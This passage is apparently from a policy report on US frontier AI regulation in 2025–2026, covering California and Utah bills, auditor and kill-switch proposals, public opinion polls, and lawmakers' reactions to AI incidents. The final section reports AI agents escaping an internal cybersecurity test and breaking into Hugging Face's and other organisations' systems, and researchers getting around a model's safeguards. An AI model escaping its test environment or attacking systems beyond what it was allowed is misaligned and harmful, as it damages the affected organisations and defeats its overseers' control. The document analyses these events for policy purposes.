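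The report probably gave the governor political cover to sign in 2025 something related to what he had rejected in 2024, and having a critic of SB 1047 among its leaders may have helped. The report had also argued for third-party assessment, and only a month after it came out, legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53, but they later removed it. Expert backing seems to have helped the provisions that companies could tolerate, but it was not enough to save the evaluator requirement, which they disliked.

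SB 53 did not fully satisfy either side. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, called it a step forward but wanted stronger minimum standards and rigorous outside evaluation. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would squeeze out startups and lead to fifty different state regimes. The first complaint seems inconsistent with the law's revenue test, which spares startups the heaviest duties. The second underlies the continuing campaign for a federal law that would override state laws.

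The compromise limited SB 53's reporting requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that developers have to report an incident only if it involves deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. When AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems in 2026, advocates complained that this threshold was too high to cover such cases.

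### A Republican bill in Utah

Utah's HB 286 was about as mild as SB 53. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican state representative and former technology sales manager who worked at Google. The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and put its heaviest duties on developers with $500 million in revenue, which had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It also gave whistleblowers a right to sue. The main provision it added to those in SB 53 was a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

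Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The White House has no formal role in Utah's legislature, but it created a veto point by making its view known to state senators of the president's party. The letter may not have been the only reason the bill failed, but cost to industry and partisan division in committee do little to explain the failure.

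On June 23 Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in a primary and won by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. The result is weak evidence that voters wanted AI regulation, because Fiefia was also known for a law that lets people move their data between social networks, and a state primary depends on many local issues. But it does show that a Republican can openly defy the White House on frontier AI and then win a Republican primary by a wide margin. Utah's senators had less to fear from their voters than they may have thought, though they could still have feared the administration for other reasons.

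The three states with frontier AI laws all had Democratic governors who had no political obligations to the White House. This makes it hard to tell how much the passage of a light transparency rule depends on its content and how much on the state where legislators propose it.

### California's auditor laws and the return of the kill switch

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires developers to get an audit, despite the misleading headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state certifies "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and bars them from jobs where they have a conflict of interest, such as reviewing their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying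 Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers benefit from volunteering because, if someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is relevant to the case, though it does not settle it.

California set up the infrastructure for audits but did not make them mandatory. Senator Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, credits the 2025 expert report with the idea in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a new AI standards and safety commission, but the signed law gives the job to an existing agency.

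Nine days later, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sped up implementation of both laws, with certification rules due by May 2027 and the auditor registry by December 2027. It also requested advice on placing auditors inside AI companies, verifying the companies' safety reports, widening the definition of a reportable incident, and requiring a "kill switch", a provision that had helped make SB 1047 controversial. The order cited the escaped agents and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products.

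The panel that Newsom convened reported on November 18. It recommended compulsory outside testing, incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown when a company will not act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, because auditors who depend on developers for work feel pressure to stay on good terms with them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also proposed a power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Such a cap is a form of pacing, and SB 1047 had no similar provision.

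None of this is law. The Legislature returns on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms through its global affairs chief, Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group. As late as June 2026, CSIS could reasonably write that the kill switch had lost traction. Within three months, the governor who had vetoed it was asking how to build one. A provision's past failure is therefore a poor guide to its prospects once circumstances change.

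### Scoring proposals by popularity and cost

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, tried to turn the politics of AI rules into something they could test. Most of their work measures how well language models predict whom a policy will affect. A pilot study in the appendix asks which proposals become law. It uses AI agents to play politicians, voters, companies and others, and assumes that each judges a proposal by a weighted sum:

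$$U = \alpha\,\text{Re-elect} + \beta\,\text{Party} + \gamma\,\text{Econ} + \delta\,\text{NatSec} + \epsilon\,\text{Safety}$$

*U* is how attractive the proposal is to that agent. The five terms are the proposal's effects on the agent's re-election and party, and on the economy, national security and AI safety. The Greek letters are the weights. Politicians give the most weight to re-election and party, and little to safety in itself. The agents' incentives are described in words, and no numerical weights are estimated from data, so the formula is best read as a statement of assumptions. An agent playing the government then combines everyone's views, giving more weight to groups with more electoral power, and produces a probability of adoption.

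Le and colleagues checked the idea against eleven past measures, coding each for public salience, from 0 to 1, and for cost to industry. They expected measures to pass when many people worried about the problem and the cost was low.

| Measure | Salience | Industry cost | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or label on election deepfakes | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on non-consensual AI imagery | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
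| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | Low | Yes |
| Anti-discrimination law | 0.55 | Medium | Yes |
| Executive directive on AI safety | 0.50 | Medium | Yes |
| Binding transparency for general-purpose models (EU) | 0.50 | High | Yes |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.50 | Low | No |
| Comprehensive federal AI law | 0.50 | High | No |
| Outright ban on facial recognition | 0.53 | High | No |
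| Frontier licence with liability | 0.40 | High | No |
| Binding frontier law in a pro-innovation country | 0.40 | High | No |

All three popular, low-cost measures passed, and four of the five costly, less salient ones failed. The fifth, the EU's transparency rule, passed, which Le and colleagues attribute to Europe's regulatory culture. Average salience was 0.68 for the measures that passed and 0.47 for those that failed.

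SB 53 is not among the eleven, but the same scheme can be applied to it. Its salience would be about 0.40, the same as for the two other frontier laws. Its cost would be low, or medium at most, because large developers already did much of what it requires. A salience of 0.40 is well below the 0.6 at which Le and colleagues start to count a measure as popular, so the scheme does not clearly predict that SB 53 would pass, as it did. In the formula's terms, Newsom could sign SB 53 because it threatened California's economy much less than SB 1047 had, even though its safety benefit was also smaller. Low cost seems to have been enough for the bill to pass without much public pressure.

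Scoring HB 286 the same way gives almost identical scores, but the bill had the opposite outcome. Nothing in the coding distinguishes California from Utah, and Le and colleagues' larger data set suggests that this omission matters. A forecast based only on the jurisdiction reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, which is the average of its accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones. A language model that read the bill without knowing the events leading up to it reached 0.80. Jurisdiction was therefore a better predictor than the bill's contents, at least in a collection where some jurisdictions adopt nearly everything and others very little.

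The eleven cases have other weaknesses. Le and colleagues coded them after the outcomes were known, so remembering that companies had defeated a measure could easily have led them to rate it as costly. They measure "salience" mostly by the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried, which is not what the term usually means. They count voluntary commitments as not adopted because they were not binding, although companies did adopt them and another part of the study gives them an 85 percent chance of adoption. The case described as a frontier licence appears to be SB 1047, which required no licence and passed both chambers.

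Eleven measures is also a very small sample. The two groups that Le and colleagues compare contain eight measures, four of them adopted. If neither popularity nor cost made any difference, all three popular measures would still have been among those four about one time in fourteen. Without those three, the average salience of the adopted measures falls to 0.52, close to the 0.47 of the failures. Cost separates the cases better, since five of the six low- or medium-cost measures passed but only one of the five costly ones did. No measure was both popular and costly, so the backtest cannot show whether strong public demand would get a burdensome frontier rule passed despite company opposition.

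In Le and colleagues' simulation, a licence requirement for frontier training has an 8 percent chance of passing in normal times and an 82 percent chance after an AI attack on the power grid. These numbers are a language model's guesses about an imagined event, and Le and colleagues do not present them as forecasts. In a separate test on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, the simulation predicted 77 percent correctly, but only 66 percent of the hard ones, and some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Le and colleagues have since recorded 68 dated predictions for pending measures, which they will score after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

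## What the public wants from AI regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best recent evidence because it asked largely the same people twice whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. "Too little" was the answer of 65 percent of 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 68 percent of 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19. Only 8 percent said "too much" in each wave.

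AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Of these, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

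Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, and 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When they had to choose a priority, 80 percent picked protecting the public interest and 19 percent picked promoting innovation.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank whose director has urged politicians to heed public demand for safety rules, asked the most detailed questions about frontier AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The institute used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys online. These are usually less reliable than the randomly recruited panels that Annenberg and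 AP-NORC used.

### What moved and what stayed the same

The rise from 65 to 68 percent in Annenberg's surveys may be noise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the estimated rise was 3.4 points, but even this was just short of statistical significance.

Opposition to data centers, by contrast, clearly grew. The share who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in the same four months, and support fell from 21 to 14 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that people became more worried about dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked opponents to explain themselves in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of the answers,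 quality of life in 15 percent and utility bills in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and a frontier safety law would not address complaints about water or noise.

Most voters already wanted to slow AI development in 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a YouGov poll of 1,001 people that year for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72 percent of voters wanted to slow it down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In January 2026, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 60 percent of voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives 71 percent for an Economist/YouGov poll published that spring. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was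 moving too fast, while AP-NORC found 64 percent the same month. Opinion can't have moved 14 points in a few days unnoticed, so most of that gap must come from wording and sampling. The same could be true of any apparent trend across these polls.

The AI Policy Institute's own results also need careful reading, because the wording of its questions changed between polls. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that the 1,228 people the institute surveyed in January 2025 preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 48 percent to 18. In June 2026 the split was 63 to 17, but the ban in that question was explicitly temporary and would last only until research proved such systems safe, which makes it easier to accept. Support for mandatory standards rose from 73 to 78 percent over the same period, but the earlier proposal also required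 approval from a government board before release.

Polls that repeat earlier questions show that opinion of AI has soured somewhat. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, which covers a December 2025 poll, reports that worry about AI rose seven points in two years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more people were using AI in March 2026 than in April 2025, but that more also thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives. Confidence in the government has barely changed. In Fox's January poll, 63 percent doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023.

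### What people choose when goals compete

A simple poll question lets people support safety without giving up anything else. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) uses a choice experiment (also called a conjoint experiment) to test which features of a rule sway people. It surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States.

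Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Before each set, they read a short text that gave similar space to the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They then picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation, would be developed by either government authorities or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these three features randomly and independently, so they could work out how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being picked.

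Safety mattered most to the public. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. People also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

Twelve points sounds small next to Fox's 80 to 19, but the two figures measure different things. Respondents picked exactly one proposal from each pair, so a gap of 12 points means that safety proposals won about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals 44 percent. In about 43 percent of pairs, though, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the choice and the average was 50 percent by construction. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the two purposes competed directly, then

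$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.57 \times p = 0.56$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.61. So safety beat innovation in roughly six direct contests out of ten. The same calculation gives government and international rules only about 53 percent each.

Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, so their figure is probably somewhat higher than the seven-country average. They also preferred government to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The main results include people who failed an attention check, and random clicking pulls any preference toward 50 percent. Even so, when people have other features to weigh, six in ten is a more realistic estimate than eight in ten of how much a safety label helps a proposal.

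Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, is out of line with what Americans want. They are right about the direction of public preferences, but even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which means many people would also accept a rule designed for innovation or written by technology firms. The experiment also did not cover frontier models, and someone who wants safety rules for police software may have no view on whether Anthropic should hire an auditor.

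### How far the wording can push an answer

Advocacy groups pay for many AI polls, and some of the wording favors their side. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of results from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 76 percent of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Respondents who agree are endorsing that reason as well as the policy. Headlines can also mislead. The figure in Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), which is based on a survey of 2,840 voters, includes everyone who wants any regulation, but only 57 percent wanted "significant" regulation.

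Support for stopping AI development is especially sensitive to the alternative a poll question offers. Common Dreams reported on a Data for Progress poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules and would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). A Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives the results of a September poll that Public First ran for Politico in the United States and five other countries. The table lists both polls alongside three of the AI Policy Institute's questions.

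| Poll | What respondents considered | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Public First, September 2026 | A pause, or continued work on more powerful AI | 45% to 51%, depending on the country |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill, for or against | 68% |
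| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it, agree or disagree | 82% |

Advocates of a pause and of transparency rules could each cite a favourable number from this table. The two questions about a temporary ban are the most informative, since the same people answered both. Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 percent once mandatory standards were available, so a ban was a second choice for most of its supporters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but those voters may not prefer a ban to every other remedy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarised a later poll by Transformer in December as finding that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.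 That finding doesn't establish a preference for a ban either, since a candidate who promised a slowdown could mean anything from slower releases to a cap on computing power.

Answers to the institute's question about data centers show the same pattern. Support for a local ban fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative became data centers with guardrails. But those guardrails included job protections such as retraining, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the safety rules.

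The results of the institute's question about state laws are easy to misread. In the survey, 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50 percent would let states act until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could instead combine the first and third groups and say that 66 percent would accept federal rules replacing state ones. Both totals include the 50 percent whose view depends on a federal law that does not exist yet.

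Pollsters with no evident stake in the result also find majority support for AI regulation, so loaded wording does not fully explain that support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. Wording can therefore shift support by about 20 points, which is enough to change which remedy is most popular, but a majority supported oversight in every version.

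### Easy agreement and thin knowledge

The institute's highest figure, 86 percent support for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, came from an agree-or-disagree question, a format in which some people agree with almost any statement. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the question mentioned no mechanism, company or cost. The result is good evidence that few people are alarmed by the idea of an off switch, but poor evidence of how voters would judge a particular law, such as SB 1047, after companies had campaigned against it.

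Many people also lack views on how regulation should work. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent preferred the states, and 33 percent were not sure. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 42 percent were unsure. Some people also changed their answers when Annenberg asked them the same question again. On a scale from 0 (the first answer did not predict the second at all) to 1 (it predicted the second perfectly), answers scored 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. Most people have real opinions on these subjects but do not hold them very firmly.

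Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who correctly answered three factual questions, including one about Anthropic, were more supportive of regulation. The test was easy, but the result is evidence against the idea that support comes from ignorance and would disappear if people learned more. In Annenberg's summer wave, a majority of heavy AI users (63 percent) also said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of non-users.

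### How Democrats and Republicans differ

The size of the party gap depends on what pollsters ask. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. AP-NORC found the same gap on whether AI is developing too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying it is. The parties were only two to six points apart on the main safety measures in the AI Policy Institute's polling, and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Fox found a six-point gap on whether protecting the public should take priority over innovation.

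Democrats and Republicans therefore disagree more about how bad things are than about what a safe system would need. Party loyalty may explain some of this disagreement, since a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticising a Republican administration. It may also explain why 57 percent of Trump's "MAGA" supporters trusted the federal government to regulate AI in Fox's January poll, when most voters did not. Republican agreement with Annenberg's question rose from 53 to 58 percent between the two waves, but each wave included only about 500 Republicans, so the rise could easily be chance.

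AI is still less partisan than most issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight, though still large. The parties divide clearly on international cooperation. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act on its own.

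Differences by age are harder to interpret than differences by party. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 percent of those under 35. Annenberg found younger people more pessimistic, with 47 percent of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. The two surveys used different questions and panels, but a candidate deciding which voters to warn about AI would choose older voters based on the first and younger voters based on the second.

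### When China or jobs come up

Companies and the White House often argue that strict rules would give China the lead in AI. Yet most voters favored caution even when a December 2025 Fox poll mentioned China, with eight in ten choosing careful development to manage risks over rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". In AP-NORC's survey, slightly under half rated competition with China as highly important, while eight in ten said the same of human control.

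Many people want both a slowdown and an American lead over China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which 2,051 adults mostly wanted AI to slow down but not stop, and mostly thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Those wishes are compatible only if China slows down too. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, Public First found 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent for carrying on, and nearly half said America should not fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Because these figures come from different questions to different people, they can't show how many people the China argument persuades. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention China to only one half. The most I would conclude is that the argument probably works best with Republicans,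 and better against proposals to stop AI than against proposals to test it.

Worry about jobs pushes opinion the other way. In CBS's poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in general, and concern about jobs was especially strong among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people in March, found that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, although voters did not see job losses as an immediate threat. This concern adds to the demand for government action, but a retraining programme would address it better than a safety test, so legislators could satisfy many of these voters without regulating frontier models.

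### Why a large majority has not produced a law

Congress has passed no frontier safety law in the three years since 72 percent of voters said they wanted AI slowed down. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Low salience is a large part of the explanation. After the November midterms, Stagwell's *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) reported that 23 percent of voters named inflation and the cost of living as the factor that mattered most, followed by democracy and jobs at 10 percent each. In an NBC exit poll, however, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two results are compatible, because an issue can weigh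 heavily on a voter's choice without being the most important factor.

Voters have also given neither party much reason to act. In AP-NORC's survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few of them saw the Democrats as a clear improvement. A party could gain by earning a reputation for handling AI well. Until one does, a legislator who blocks an AI bill risks little, because voters who want action are unsure whom to blame.

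The demand is also vague enough that weak measures could satisfy it. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent said AI companies should be responsible for AI safety, 28 percent said the government, and 26 percent said an independent third party. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord in September that relied mostly on voluntary measures. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory review to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, but voters who follow AI only casually may well mistake a signed accord for regulation.

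A large majority of the public supported AI regulation both before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53, so public opinion can't explain why one bill failed and the other became law. But this steady support means that a politician who votes for mandatory testing is unlikely to lose many voters over it, even in a Republican district.

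## How the AI incidents of 2026 reached lawmakers

Events explain Washington's sudden bursts of activity on AI in 2026 better than public support, which was steady. In April a new model alarmed security officials. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and in September people who had built these models warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone. Politicians reacted to each event within days, but by late November Congress had passed no frontier safety law.

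### The spring models

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company kept it from the public. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access so they could strengthen their defences first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. A week later, Axios reported that administration officials had held calls with technology and security executives, and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leading the response. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that experts disagreed about how alarming the model was, with some seeing a major break from earlier models and others an expected next step.

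Congress took longer and worked mostly in private. By mid-May the House Homeland Security Committee had met with Anthropic behind closed doors, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of “Mythos” AI Model* (2026). MeriTalk reported that a senior Defense Department official called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" at a public event on May 14. The first formal measure came on June 2, eight weeks after the announcement, when Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit models for voluntary testing.

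In mid-June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department lifted the controls about two weeks later.

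Members of Congress learned of the controls from the press. Within days, Politico interviewed about a dozen of them for an article reposted as Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). Even Ted Cruz, whose Senate Commerce Committee is responsible for AI policy, had not been briefed. Most of those interviewed drew conclusions that fit their existing politics. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked why companies could release such models without testing. Elizabeth Warren wanted export controls on chips bound for China, and Brian Schatz took the episode as a sign that the administration no longer believed in free markets.

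Two Republicans were more open to oversight than their party's record would suggest. John Curtis of Utah said everybody was realising that "you need some type of government oversight", but that lawmakers were still struggling with what kind. Todd Young of Indiana thought the events could "conceivably" bring the parties together on a system for reviewing new models. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, said he would certainly support a bill for mandatory review if there were one. The main bipartisan draft at the time, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, did not require such review. In Kingdon's terms, lawmakers had a problem and some willingness to act, but no agreed proposal. Some Democrats also preferred to wait, hoping to win the House in November and then write stronger rules.

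### OpenAI's July disclosure

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and searched for the answers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face said the agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, but found no evidence that it had altered any public models or datasets.

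More disclosures soon followed. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, Anthropic revealed on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations on separate occasions, the first in April. Meta had a similar incident.

Casar, a Texas Democrat who already favoured AI regulation, was among the first lawmakers to react. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that he wanted mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. The White House response was milder. An official said only that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*.

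On July 23 House members introduced two bipartisan bills. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues offered the FRONTIER Act, which centres on independent audits. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, offered the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

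Lieu and Moran had drafted their bill before the breach became public. The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement and eight before OpenAI's. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out this timing at the time. The June export controls may have prompted the draft, though. In its announcement of the bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. The idea was older than those controls, since California's SB 1047 had included a shutdown duty in 2024.

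The bill may not cover the Hugging Face incident, even though the announcement presented it as a remedy for incidents of that kind. Its reporting requirement and the government's shutdown power would apply only to incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that a model that has escaped is no longer being red-teamed, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But anyone drafting the bill in response to the breach would probably have settled this question, so the ambiguity is good evidence that the breach brought the bill publicity but did not influence its contents.

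Other lawmakers used the breach to promote ideas they already had. Before the disclosure, Warner had proposed government testing of powerful models, and he said afterwards that the incident was "precisely why" it was needed. Moran had introduced an incident-reporting bill in June, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This was probably the bill in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which a single Republican introduced on June 25. Obernolte told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the breach showed the need to properly fund the federal body that assesses frontier models.

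The breach had no single obvious remedy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for unrestricted open models, because commercial American models had refused to help his company analyse the attack and the company had turned to a Chinese one. A writer in Lawfare accepted that the breach was real but thought OpenAI had also used it to advertise its models' power.

### A slow August

Organised groups tried to keep the issue alive, as Birkland would expect. On July 31, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the breach a "historic inflection point" and asked for an immediate congressional investigation. But on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Cruz had postponed a planned committee session on AI bills because senators could not agree on a package, according to the law firm Buchanan. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs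 the House committee in charge of the FRONTIER Act, was unsure whether the committee would get to any AI bill before the election.

As the minority party, House Democrats could not schedule hearings or compel anyone to answer their questions, so they wrote letters. On August 10, twenty-nine of them asked OpenAI to explain its breach, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), and a similar letter went to Anthropic. Nineteen Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the companies' chief executives testify, as MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) reported. Anthropic replied two weeks later, and Rep. Greg Casar called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter, partly because the company had not released its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

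Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the breach only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier models would have required them to tell even a government agency. Anthropic's April incident, for example, could have no political effect until the company disclosed it in late July. The timing of an AI focusing event therefore depends largely on when a company investigates and what it decides to publish, whereas an oil spill becomes public whether or not the shipping company wants it to. In early August the White House showed selected companies its framework for testing models, which according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contained no process for public incident reporting.

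### The September warnings

On September 8 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams reported that two Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks said developers continued because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead.

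Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier safety warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that some of those who spoke up did not often engage forcefully in AI debates. Democrats led the response, including Patty Murray, the party's senior member on the Senate's spending committee, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Fewer Republicans joined in, but Anna Paulina Luna asked Johnson for a special session on AI. On September 9 Josh Hawley sent OpenAI questions about the July breach. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that there were sixteen questions, with an October 1 deadline.

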